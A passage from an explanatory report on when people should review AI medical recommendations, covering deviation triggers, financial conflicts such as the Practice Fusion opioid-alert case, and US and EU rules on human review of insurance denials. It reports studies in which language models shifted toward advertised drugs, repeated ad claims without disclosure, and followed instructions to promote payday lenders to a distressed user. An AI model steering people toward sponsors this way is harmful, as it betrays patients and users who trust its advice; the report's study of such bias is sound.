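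In practice, the software is more likely to let biased advice through than to flag good advice. It flags good advice only when under-treatment is so severe that proper care has become rare, as with the 4% above. If doctors had referred 20% of the women instead, it would have flagged nothing. Biased advice passes at almost any level of under-treatment, so a hospital that takes the absence of a flag as reassurance will be misled.

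Usual care can also be poor for everyone. In a 2026 trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 visits in which a language model had raised a red alert, its most serious warning. The panel rated 92% of the model's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but judged the clinicians' decisions justified in only 28% of the visits. Clinicians in the trial surely did better overall, since the panel reviewed only visits with red alerts. Still, software trained on such clinics' records would learn the unjustified decisions as typical and might flag the better advice.

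The baseline also changes once an AI tool is in use. If a tool favors one of two equivalent drugs and doctors mostly accept its advice, next year's records will show that drug as the usual choice, and a model retrained on them will treat that preference as normal. A hospital can avoid this by training the model only on records from before the tool arrived, but those records become outdated. In data on US kidney donations, for example, the share of kidneys that a patient accepted within the first 100 offers fell by 14 percentage points between the late 2010s and the mid-2020s.

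### Comparing with guidelines instead of habit

One reply to the objection is that software could compare recommendations with a better standard, such as clinical guidelines, which rest on evidence about what works. If a guideline called for a referral, the software would catch the missing referrals in the example above.

This works where a guideline gives a clear answer, but guidelines often don't. Ji's review of earlier work points out that patients and their treatments vary too much for a single guideline or standard pathway to define what is normal. Where a guideline allows a range, as with the follow-up visits at two to six weeks, a tool can favor one end of it without departing from the guideline.

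Advice can also follow a guideline and still be unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) evaluated a language model in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and found that the model's management guidance matched local guidelines in all but 14. They also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits. Even if all 14 mismatches were among those 115, a guideline check would have passed at least 101 visits with a harmful recommendation. Sixty-seven of the harmful recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes.

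Language models can do some of the comparison because they can read guidelines and drug references. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (2025) gave a model reference material and tested it on 40 invented cases containing 91 prescribing errors. A pharmacist working with the model did better than either alone. Because the researchers had planted the errors, they could calculate that the pair found 61% of them. Of the problems the pair raised, 57% were real.

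#### An audit of 113 rules for donated kidneys

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, October 2026) goes beyond comparing recommendations with typical treatment and checks typical treatment itself. It studies kidneys from deceased donors in the US, nearly 30% of which never reach a patient. The organization handling a kidney offers it to patients in a fixed order. If the organization expects many refusals, it can skip patients and offer the kidney elsewhere before it deteriorates, which is unfair to those skipped.

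The researchers trained two models on past offers to predict whether someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. Both models produce readable rules, such as "if the donor was under this age and the kidney scored above this level, then the chance of acceptance is low." A rule decides a case only if its 99% confidence interval lies entirely on one side of a cut-off, which is based on how serious each kind of wrong prediction is relative to the other. The models decided 93.5% of 21,574 test kidneys. They left the other 6.5% undecided, usually because both models were too uncertain and otherwise because they contradicted each other. In practice, those kidneys would go to a human expert.

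So far this is a deviation model like the others, since it reproduces what transplant centers did. Pollack and colleagues say that past decisions are not ground truth, so they asked an AI agent based on GPT-6 to compare the 113 rules behind the settled cases with published research. The agent provisionally kept 62 rules, referred 43 to physicians and proposed reconsidering eight.

In all eight cases, the learned rule sent the kidney out of sequence and the agent proposed keeping it in the normal order. In six of them, the donor had high creatinine, a waste product that builds up when kidneys work badly. Centers had often refused such kidneys. The agent cited studies in which kidneys with a recent, sudden injury lasted about as well after transplant as others, if nothing else was wrong with them. If the studies are right, the software had learned a habit that wastes good kidneys, and a reviewer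 who looked at one refusal at a time might never have questioned it.

Reversing a rule would not necessarily save a kidney, though. If surgeons keep refusing these organs, offering them in the normal order only adds refusals while the kidneys deteriorate. Pollack and colleagues acknowledge that the change makes sense only if the research holds up and clinicians start accepting the kidneys.

The audit is a proof of concept. The agent chose its own 20 sources and wrote its own criteria, and it was encouraged to keep or reverse rules freely. No clinical panel has checked its verdicts, so the 62 rules it kept may not all be sound. The approach is attractive because a few physicians could read 113 rules in about a week but could never reopen all 21,574 cases.

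Reading the 113 rules would not have caught every kind of bias. Earlier research found socioeconomic differences between the patients who receive kidneys out of sequence and those who do not. The rules could not contain that unfairness, because the models used information about donors only and determine whether a kidney leaves the normal order, not who gets it next.

### Comparing flags between groups

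The other response is to keep the trigger and monitor which patients it flags. Suppose an AI tool makes 1,000 recommendations for each of two groups, and the software flags 20 in the first group and 60 in the second. If reviewers find 10 faulty recommendations among those flagged in each group, the first group has 10 false alarms and the second has 50.

There are at least two possible explanations. The records may contain too few patients from the second group for the model's probabilities to be reliable, or usual care for that group may be poor, so that proper treatment looks unusual. A hospital can check the first by counting the past cases behind each estimate. To help check the second, it can record whether each flagged recommendation was for or against treatment. If most of the 50 false alarms were recommendations to treat, and reviewers approved them, the hospital has good evidence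 that its doctors were under-treating the group before it adopted the AI. Software can easily sort flags this way, since the Pittsburgh studies already separated missing drugs from drugs that patients should have stopped. However, the 2013 evaluation reported its results by type of alert, not by patient group.

Equal flag rates would prove much less. In the chest-pain example with a 20% referral rate for women, the software flags no one of either sex, so the flag rates are equal even though men get twice as many referrals. To detect this disparity, the hospital has to compare the recommendations themselves, including those that no trigger selected.

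### Patients who should get unusual care

Some flagged recommendations are unusual because the patient is unusual. Janoudi, Uzun and colleagues (2024) sort the causes of outliers into four kinds in *Outlier analysis for accelerating clinical discovery*. An error might be an extra digit in a patient's weight. A fault is a breakdown in the underlying system, such as heart failure that leaves a patient short of breath. A natural deviation is an extreme but healthy value, as in a very tall person. A novelty is something existing knowledge does not explain, such as a drug that unexpectedly improves a second disease. A deviation score does not distinguish between these causes, so an absurd dose and a clever one may both score 0.99.

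The reason for the departure is often in the record, but in a form the software can't use. In one false alarm from the 2013 study, the software recommended continuing heparin two days after heart surgery, as doctors normally would. But the patient was returning to the operating room because of persistent bleeding, which heparin would have made worse, and only the free-text progress notes mentioned this. Newer language models can read such notes, which should remove some of these false alarms. In another case, the software recommended stopping warfarin when a test showed that the patient's blood was clotting more slowly than normal. But a patient with a mechanical heart valve needs it to clot even more slowly.

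New drugs are also difficult to assess because they have almost no history. A model either has no estimate for them, so the trigger never flags them, or gives them a probability near zero, so it flags every recommendation. In both cases, the result doesn't depend on whether the drug suits the patient. Hospitals would do better to use a separate rule for new drugs until enough records exist.

These false alarms can harm patients as well as waste time. The patients most likely to need unusual care, such as those with rare diseases or several illnesses at once, are also the most likely to have their recommendations held for review. A hurried reviewer may change the recommendation to the typical treatment, which is easier to defend if something goes wrong. The software should therefore show the reviewer the patient's details and the estimated probability, and ask for a reason whichever way the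 reviewer decides. If reviewers have to explain only departures from typical care, they will usually choose typical care.

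## How should recommendations that earn someone money be checked?

The third trigger is financial and depends on who gains from a recommendation. Money can influence a recommendation in at least four ways. A drug maker can pay a software company to build in advice that favors its product. It can also buy advertising, which may appear beside the software's answers or in the text the software reads before answering. The tool's owner may own the clinic, laboratory or pharmacy that the tool recommends. An insurer or its contractor may gain when the tool advises against care. In the WISeR pilot, for example, contractors earn a share of the spending that their refusals prevent.

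### The alert that an opioid maker paid for

Sponsorship of alerts in medical software has already led to a criminal case. Practice Fusion made electronic health records software that showed doctors alerts while they treated patients. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company asked a major opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert meant to make doctors prescribe more extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion promised the opioid maker a good return from the added prescriptions. The opioid maker's marketing department provided the money and helped design the alert.

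The department also alleged that Practice Fusion had made similar deals with drug companies over 13 other alerts. Sponsors could choose the guidelines behind an alert and the criteria for showing it to doctors, and they sometimes wrote the wording. The alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. Doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, but the department did not estimate how many they would have written anyway.

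In 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, of which about $26.4 million was a criminal fine and forfeited proceeds and up to $118.6 million was for civil settlements with the federal government and the states. Not all of the money was for the kickbacks, because the civil settlement also covered an allegation that the company had misrepresented its software's features to obtain federal certification. Practice Fusion admitted the opioid scheme under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but postpone the prosecution while a company meets certain conditions. The other civil claims remain allegations.

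One condition was that an independent organization must approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion can use it. This is a better check than relying on the doctor. A doctor who saw the pain alert could compare it with the patient's chart but could not know that a marketing department had helped design it. An outside reviewer who reads the contract and the alert's criteria can see the connection, and needs to review the alert only once for all the patients it will affect.

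### What the anti-kickback rule prohibits

Prosecutors charged Practice Fusion with violating the federal Anti-Kickback Statute and with conspiring with the opioid maker to violate it. The statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully ask for, accept, offer or pay anything of value in return for referrals, or for ordering, arranging or recommending goods and services that a federal program such as Medicare pays for. Practice Fusion committed this crime by taking money to arrange for doctors to prescribe more opioids, though it did not prescribe or sell them itself.

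The statute does not require prosecutors to show that any particular prescription was wrong for the patient, or that the doctors who followed the alert knew about the payment. It can therefore apply to a bias that no reviewer would find in a chart. A kickback can also make the resulting Medicare bills false claims, which was the basis for part of the civil settlement. The statute does not cover payments that concern only privately insured patients, but some state laws do.

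Proving intent is the hard part. In the Practice Fusion case, investigators had evidence of a payment, a sales pitch and an alert whose criteria people had chosen. *Blame It on the Bot*, by the lawyers Robbins and Pietragallo (2025), explains why machine learning could leave investigators with less evidence. In one hypothetical example, a laboratory gives doctors a free diagnostic tool and pays them for each patient whose results they send back as "training data". The tool learns from past referrals to favor that laboratory, and a year later its users send the laboratory 80% of their tests. No one programmed the tool to do this. The doctors can say that they followed objective advice, and the laboratory can say that it paid for data.

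Robbins and Pietragallo suggest that the arrangement could become criminal once both sides notice the pattern and continue anyway. Prosecutors might then treat each later payment as a new violation. They could also use statistical evidence, such as a jump in referrals after the tool was introduced. If a hospital tracks its tool's recommendations but ignores what it finds, its records may therefore become evidence against it. Not looking is also risky, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

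### What an advertisement does to a model's answer

Practice Fusion's sponsors needed the company to change its software, but to influence a large language model's recommendations, a sponsor may only need to get an advertisement into the text that the model reads.

Mahmud Omar of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and colleagues tested whether drug advertisements influence AI medical advice in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. They ran four experiments with 12 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, using 33 clinical scenarios, and collected 258,559 responses. According to Infobae's *Anuncios de medicamentos pueden influir en los consejos médicos de la IA* (2026), each model received the same physician-written case with and without a real, clearly labeled drug advertisement just before it. Because only the advertisement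 changed in this paired test, a consistent difference between the two sets of answers must come from the advertisement.

When the models had to recommend one of four named drugs, they chose the advertised one 35.0% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it, according to HealthDay (2026). In four model-scenario combinations, the model never chose the drug without the advertisement and always chose it with it.

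The average combines very different results for different companies' models. Inc. Russia reports that in an earlier version of the paper, the shift toward the advertised drug was 29.8 percentage points for Google's models, 10.9 for OpenAI's and about 2 for Anthropic's. A hospital could therefore reduce the problem by choosing its model carefully, but it would have to test again after each update.

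The models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of the open answers that the researchers checked. Open answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, while other answers repeated 19.4%. A doctor reading such an answer could easily mistake a marketing claim for the model's own clinical reasoning.

The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or inferior drugs. That is good for patients' safety, but it also means the advertisements worked mainly where a reviewer would have nothing to correct. At the study's average rates, a tool would recommend the advertised drug to 476 of 1,000 patients instead of 350. A reviewer who checked all 476 cases would find a reasonable drug in nearly every one and could not tell from the charts which 126 extra recommendations the advertisement caused.

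Models may be less resistant to recommending inferior products when the company that runs the tool tells them to. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, gave 12 models background instructions to promote certain sponsors. In one experiment, the user was in financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. Two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials. Omar's advertisements described a drug without telling the model to recommend it, so his reassuring result may not apply when a tool's operator has told it to promote a product.

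Omar's experiment did not include the advertising systems of real chatbots or measure whether doctors or patients followed the advice. It shows that a model's recommendations can change, but not that any patient received a different drug as a result.

### Should doctors' tools carry advertising?

The largest test case is OpenEvidence, a free service that answers clinicians' questions from medical journals and guidelines. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* reports the company's claim that about 65% of US doctors used it in April 2026, in almost 27 million clinical encounters. Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, citing the Financial Times, reports that advertising is expected to bring in $400 million to $500 million in 2026. Many of the advertisers make drugs or medical devices.

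OpenEvidence says that it keeps an "impenetrable separation" between its answers and its advertisements. It says that two unconnected systems produce them, that advertisers can never influence an answer, and that it clearly labels each advertisement. It also says that advertising lets it serve doctors in small practices for free, on the same terms as those at large institutions. The company's advertising policy, last updated in August 2024, allows advertisements related to the content around them and "native" advertisements, which resemble the surrounding material. The company can change the policy at any time.

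Nina Singh and Michelle Mello examined such tools in *JAMA* in June 2026. According to a summary on Populer, they are concerned that targeted advertisements can influence clinicians, especially when clinicians see many of them or see them next to a relevant question. They also see a benefit, because advertising lets clinicians use the tools even if their employers do not pay for a subscription. They call for advertisements to be separated and clearly labeled, as OpenEvidence promises, and for strict limits on targeting them to the doctor's question. They want health systems and professional organizations to provide oversight.

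Free access to OpenEvidence is a substantial benefit. Mint puts its US users at roughly 650,000 physicians, so its expected advertising revenue is about $600 to $800 a year per physician. Subscriptions that raised the same income would cost doctors or their employers about that much.

EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* urges doctors not to use tools with drug advertisements at all. EBSCO sells a competing subscription tool, so it stands to gain from this advice, but its comparison with medical journals is fair. The international guidelines of medical journal editors advise against selling advertisements for placement beside related articles. Showing a drug advertisement while a doctor waits for an answer about the disease comes close to what those guidelines discourage. A column in the Italian newspaper Avvenire, *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), accepts that nobody claims the advertisements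 determine which treatments are recommended, but argues that how a tool earns money will sooner or later shape its priorities.

Much of this dispute arises because OpenEvidence is defending its answers, while its critics worry mostly about the doctors who read them. If the two systems really are unconnected, advertisements never reach the model, and the effect that Omar measured cannot occur there. An advertisement beside the answer can still influence the doctor, which is presumably why drug companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on advertising. Only the proposed limits on targeting address that risk. A trial comparing what doctors prescribe with and without the advertisements would do more to settle the matter than either side's arguments.

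Doctors' own checking is unlikely to help much, because a recommendation for a familiar, heavily advertised drug will rarely surprise them. According to SoylentNews, most of the doctors NBC News interviewed said they opened the sources behind an answer only when the result was unexpected.

### How a register could trigger a review

A financial trigger can work only if the hospital knows who profits from which recommendations. The hospital therefore needs a register of interests, which lists payments and ownership ties that could affect a recommendation. The US government keeps a public register called Open Payments, where drug and device makers report what they pay to doctors, some other clinicians and teaching hospitals. It does not cover payments to software companies, so it would not have revealed the Practice Fusion deal. Worst Pills, Best Pills describes a bill that would add drug makers'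 payments to telehealth companies and social media influencers, but this would still leave out most makers of clinical software.

A hospital would have to build most of its register itself. It could require the software vendor, as a condition of purchase, to name its sponsors, advertisers, owners and affiliated businesses and to report any changes. It could copy payments to its doctors from Open Payments. It should also list its own interests, such as a rebate from a drug maker or a share in an imaging center. These are easy to leave out because the hospital runs the register.

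Software would then compare each recommendation with the register and flag any match. The register should list drug classes as well as brands, because a recommendation could benefit a sponsor without naming its product. Practice Fusion's alert, for example, was designed to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids, a whole class of drugs.

Shared ownership is harder for software to detect, because the text of the advice may be neutral. Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz (2026), in *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, compare two chatbots that give a patient the same sound advice to see a clinician. One stops there, while the other also opens a partly completed booking form for a clinic owned by the chatbot's owner and leaves the patient to search for any other clinic. The software would have to check which clinic the form is for as well as what the answer recommends.

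Wójcik and colleagues warn against treating such a tie as proof of steering, since booking within one system may be quicker and safer. They found no direct evidence that health chatbots favor their owners' services, and one study they cite found chatbot answers less commercially biased than ordinary internet search. Two of the three authors work for LUX MED, a private health-care company in Poland, so they have a stake in the question. Still, their caution fits the purpose of a trigger, which is to select cases for a closer look.

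Refusals of care need a different kind of entry in the register because they don't recommend a product that could be matched. If an insurer's contractor earns money by refusing care, the register has to treat every refusal as a match. In WISeR, the contractor that profits from a refusal also supplies the clinician who must review it.

The reviewer should have no stake in the outcome. This rules out the vendor's staff and any treating doctor who has taken speaking fees from the drug's maker. A hospital pharmacist is a natural choice for most drugs. If the hospital earns a rebate on the drug, it could ask a pharmacist at another hospital instead. The reviewer also needs to know the financial tie, the reasonable alternatives and their prices, because the patient's chart contains none of these.

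Flagging every recommendation with a financial tie could create more cases than a pharmacist can review. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 drug recommendations a day and 30% of them are for products of companies that advertise on the platform. Flagging them all would send the pharmacist 300 cases a day, or 25 hours of work at five minutes each. The hospital could instead flag a recommendation only when the financial tie concerns that drug or its class and an equally good alternative costs less. If one in six of the 300 met that test, the pharmacist would have 50 cases a day, or about four hours of work.

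### When the reviewer finds nothing wrong

Even an independent pharmacist with all this information will rightly approve most flagged recommendations, such as the one for blood-pressure drug A. She can stop an opioid prescription for mild back pain, sponsored or not, but she has no reason to stop a suitable drug. Her approvals could mislead the hospital if a vendor cited hundreds of them as proof that its tool is neutral, because they show only that each choice was medically acceptable.

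When drugs are truly interchangeable, the hospital doesn't need to prove that the tool is biased. It can decide in advance that patients will receive the cheapest equivalent drug, whatever the tool recommends, unless there is a medical reason for another. The pharmacist then has to check only for such a reason. If she applies the rule to every case, any bias in the tool has no effect on which drug patients receive. The rule doesn't work for drugs that differ in ways that matter, for example when one causes less bleeding but another needs fewer doses. Those are also the cases in which an advertisement's claims can sound most like clinical reasoning.

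Asking the tool to lay out the alternatives may help in some of these cases. Maier and colleagues also tested their models as travel assistants with instructions that mentioned sponsoring airlines. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the other one. Ten open-source models recommended it 46.9% of the time on average, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. For the two OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53.0% to zero. A pharmacist could ask for the same kind of table. However, the table made it obvious that the sponsored flight was worse. Two similar drugs at the same price would look equally good in a table, and the tool could keep choosing the sponsored one.

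### What labels and separation can do

The register depends on disclosure, since the hospital cannot match a payment it does not know about. Disclosure does much less to protect the person reading the advice. The advertisements in Omar's experiment were clearly labeled, and the models still shifted toward the advertised drugs.

People may not reliably notice or resist recommendations that earn someone money. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a selection in which a random fifth were designated as sponsored. When a chatbot was instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of participants chose one. With a warning and "Sponsored" labels added, 55.5% still did, a drop that could be due to chance. Without the warning and labels, only 22.3% noticed any steering. The effect on doctors could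 be smaller, because they know far more about drugs than people browsing for a novel know about books. But a doctor with several suitable drugs may have as little reason to resist a suggestion as a reader choosing between novels.

The same experiment gives some support for separation. When the chatbot placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of participants chose one, compared with 22.4% for an ordinary search page that also put sponsored books near the top. This difference could also be due to chance. Persuasion by the chatbot had a far larger effect than position on the screen, which suggests that a hospital should focus most on keeping commercial material out of the model's instructions and the text it reads.

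A hospital cannot see from the outside whether a vendor keeps advertising separate from its tool's clinical recommendations. Omar's team recommends that developers test their systems with and without promotional content, tell users when a system has received advertising, and keep promotion apart from clinical advice. A hospital could ask for the results of those tests before buying a tool. It could also compare how often the tool recommends a drug before and during an advertising campaign for that drug on the platform. If advertising and recommendations are separate, the campaign alone should not change how often the tool recommends the drug.

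Labeling advertisements and keeping them separate from answers cannot deal with promotion that a model picks up from the internet. Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Advertising and large language models*, warn that a company could publish large numbers of favorable articles and reviews so that models absorb them and repeat their claims as a neutral summary. OpenAI, which began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, says that it labels them and that they do not influence the answers. Even if that is true, it offers no protection here, because a company can promote its drug this way without buying an advertisement or paying the maker of the tool. A register would contain no payment to match, and the hospital could notice the influence only in the tool's recommendations.

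## What do laws require the human reviewer to do?

Hospitals and insurers can choose whether to use price, deviation or financial triggers for human review. But US law requires many insurers to have a clinician review the decision before they refuse care as medically unnecessary. This rule applies regardless of what the service costs, how unusual it is or who profits from it, so a $40 blood test gets the same protection as a $17,200 nerve stimulator.

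### Medicare Advantage

Under federal rules, a Medicare Advantage plan that expects to refuse all or part of a service as medically unnecessary must first have a physician or other suitable professional review the decision, according to the law firm Snell & Wilmer's guide *When the Algorithm Cuts Both Ways* (2026). The reviewer needs expertise in the relevant field of medicine. The plan must also employ a medical director who is responsible for the clinical accuracy of all such decisions.

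A Medicare plan's coverage decision must take account of the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes, as well as Medicare's coverage criteria. This requirement, in the federal regulations under *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections* (eCFR), does not mention AI. CMS explained in a memo to plans, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), that an algorithm may assist with a decision, but that a plan breaks the rule if its algorithm decides from a larger data set instead of the patient's own record.

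Suppose software predicts that a woman recovering from a hip fracture will need 17 days in a nursing facility. Her plan can use the prediction to prepare for her discharge, but can't use it alone to stop paying on day 17. Someone must first reassess her and find that she no longer needs that level of care. If the plan stops paying and she files a fast-track appeal, the plan has to prove that ending the care was correct. Patients suing UnitedHealth allege that it relied on such predictions.

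The memo also requires a plan that writes its own coverage criteria to publish them, and it bars the plan's software from applying unpublished criteria or changing the published ones over time. This would prohibit a tool from gradually requiring more evidence of need.

CMS told plans to make sure, before using a tool, that it does not introduce or worsen bias, but gave them no method or standard for checking. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Wall Street and Industry React Favorably to CMS Medicare Advantage Rate Increase* reports that in April 2025 the agency declined to adopt proposed rules that would have added guardrails on plans' use of AI. RISE's *First look at the 2026 Medicare Advantage final rule* reports that CMS said it would keep considering the subject.

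### California and Arizona

California's SB 1120, signed in 2024, allows an insurer's staff to approve a request, but only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may refuse or modify it (AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024). Cutting 20 requested therapy visits to 12 therefore needs the same review as refusing all 20. The reviewer must consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The insurer must give the requesting doctor the reviewer's name and direct telephone number, so the doctor can challenge the reviewer directly.

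The law prohibits AI software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and from basing a determination solely on data about a group of patients. An insurer could use a deviation score to choose which requests a clinician reads, but it could not refuse a treatment just because similar patients rarely receive it.

Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review" each refusal of a claim or prior authorization on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

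The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) describes Arizona's law as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker, and the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) lists it among four state laws from 2025 against AI denials. The enacted text never mentions AI, but an earlier version in the Arizona Legislature would have banned AI refusals outright and made it unprofessional conduct for a clinician to refuse care without an individual review.

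The final wording allows a weak review. The director reviews "the denial", so software can recommend a refusal and present it to her for approval, which is when automation bias is most likely to matter. The word "solely" also sets a low bar, because a director who glances at the chart and accepts the software's reasoning could argue that she relied on both. Unlike the California and Medicare Advantage rules, the bill does not require her to have expertise in the service concerned.

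Arizona has also made it harder to see who is responsible for a denial. Since September 2025, the medical director no longer has to sign a written denial of prior authorization, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. Insurers must still keep internal records of who was responsible.

State laws like these don't reach most workers with insurance through an employer. Those workers are in self-funded plans, where the employer pays the claims itself, and federal law generally exempts such plans from state insurance rules. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes that the federal standard for employer plans, a "full and fair" review, has no official interpretation for AI. Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review refusals that involve clinical issues, but that pledge is voluntary.

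Only nine states had laws specifically about AI in coverage decisions as of April 2026, according to a KFF count in Digital Health Insights. The Trump administration wants Congress to override many state AI laws, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court. The National Health Law Program argues in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* that an executive order alone cannot override state law.

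### Software may approve, but a person must refuse

Under all these rules, an insurer can generally let software approve a request without human review, but only a person can refuse one. Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, has a similar rule for its private plans. The regulation in the eCFR requires a person with appropriate expertise to make any decision to refuse a service or authorize less than the doctor requested.

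Requiring human review of refusals but not approvals makes sense as a protection for patients. A mistaken refusal can leave someone untreated, while the insurer bears most of the cost of a mistaken approval and has its own reasons to look for such mistakes. Software approvals also spare patients a wait. The weakness, as in WISeR, is that nobody checks the approvals.

Aetna's chief technology officer, Nathan Frank, says in TechTarget's *Aetna CTO talks prior auth AI strategy, AI governance* that AI approves around 82% of the insurer's prior authorization requests in real time. The rest go to people, and AI gathers the information they need. "AI is not going to deny care," Frank says. The 82% figure doesn't show how many of the remaining requests are refused, or how often the reviewers disagree with what the software shows them.

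Critics reply that software can influence refusals without issuing any. Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, which manages billing for hospitals and so tends to be on the other side from insurers, told TechTarget that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests from each of two groups of patients, and the two sets are equally sound overall. The software approves 900 from the first group and 700 from the second. Reviewers read the rest and refuse 20% in each group, or 20 requests from the first and 60 from the second. A clinician has reviewed all 80 refusals, as the law requires, and may have had a good reason for each. Yet patients in the second group are three times as likely to be refused, because the software approved most of the first group's weak requests.

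The reviewer can't see this from her own cases, since the approved requests never reach her. She may also see only part of the chart. If the software chooses what she sees and leaves out a failed course of physical therapy, a request for surgery will look premature, however carefully she reads the summary.

California's ban on software that delays care would be hard to apply to requests that software refers to a person, even though those take longer than requests it approves at once. If every referral counted as a delay, insurers could use software only to approve requests and would have no lawful way to send doubtful ones to a clinician. The subdivision on AI defines artificial intelligence but not delay.

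These rules also cover only refusals, on the assumption that an insurer gains by refusing. They don't cover diagnoses added to a patient's record, which can also benefit Medicare Advantage plans because Medicare pays them more for sicker members. In February 2026 the inspector general of the US health department listed AI-generated prompts that query doctors through their records software as a potentially abusive practice. Snell & Wilmer reads the guidance as a warning that a perfunctory sign-off on such prompts will not satisfy regulators.

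### Software that clinicians use

When software advises a doctor and no insurance denial is involved, the law usually regulates the tool and lets the hospital decide which cases need human review. The European Union's AI Act, the most demanding example, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. These are likely to include many diagnostic tools, triage software and clinical decision support, according to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*.

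Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The hospital must also monitor the system and keep its logs, which could help it look for bias across many cases. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

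The EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each medical recommendation. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, Article 14 generally requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no similar rule for medical decisions.

Dennstädt and colleagues report that only 26% of hospital representatives in a European Commission study felt ready for the EU AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so hospitals should check the current dates.

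In the US, the rule that most directly addresses bias patterns comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programs. A 2024 regulation applied it to decision support tools. Hospitals, insurers and other covered organizations had until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of those characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. The Trump administration has since reversed much of the Biden administration's AI policy, so these organizations should confirm that the regulation still stands.

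The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so it can miss biased tools. KFF describes algorithms that used patients' past health care costs to estimate how much care they needed. The algorithms greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, whose costs were often lower because they had less access to care. A tool can make this mistake without using race as an input, so a hospital that searched its tools for race would not find it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone would have to compare the tool's results between groups to detect the problem.

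In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) loosened its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but it cannot remove that condition because Congress wrote it into the law.

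The condition requires only that a clinician be able to check a recommendation, so a tool that lists its sources may meet it even if hardly anyone opens them. The condition also offers little protection against a pattern of bias, because the sources behind one recommendation can't show how often the tool recommends an equivalent drug.

### Rules without a test of the reviewer

The rules differ considerably in when they apply, but none sets a minimum review time or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

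| Rule | When it applies | Minimum time per case | Test of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Full or partial refusal for lack of medical necessity | None | None for reviewers; plans should check tools for bias before use |
| California SB 1120 | Refusal or modification for lack of medical necessity | None; a decision is due within five business days, or 72 hours if urgent | Periodic review of the tool's accuracy, with no required score |
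| Arizona HB 2175 | Refusal for lack of medical necessity | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Use of a high-risk system | None | Monitoring of the system, with no required catch rate |
| Section 1557 regulation | Use of a tool with inputs such as race, sex or age | None | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce discrimination |
| FDA exemption | Developer wants to avoid device regulation | None | None for reviewers |

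A law that sets a deadline for reviews but no minimum time gives insurers a financial reason to review quickly. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests a day and, like Aetna, refers 18% of them to people. At ten minutes each, the 1,800 reviews take 300 hours and require 40 reviewers working seven and a half hours each. At one minute each, they require four reviewers and cost a tenth as much. Both arrangements meet California's deadlines, so disputes over very short reviews, such as Cigna's, have to depend on less precise requirements, such as whether a doctor exercised independent judgment.

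A regulator could still test reviewers without setting a minimum time. Snell & Wilmer advises health care organizations to record when clinicians review, modify or reject AI recommendations, mainly to defend themselves in investigations. Those records would also show how often each reviewer disagrees with the software. If a medical director accepted all 5,000 refusals the software recommended, either the software made almost no mistakes or her review added almost nothing. An independent doctor could find out which by rereading a random sample of the charts. California already requires insurers to open their tools to state inspection, and inspectors could run this test then. The sample would also have to include approved requests, because the disparity between the two groups of patients arose from requests that no clinician had read.

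## Do clinicians notice when an AI recommendation is biased?

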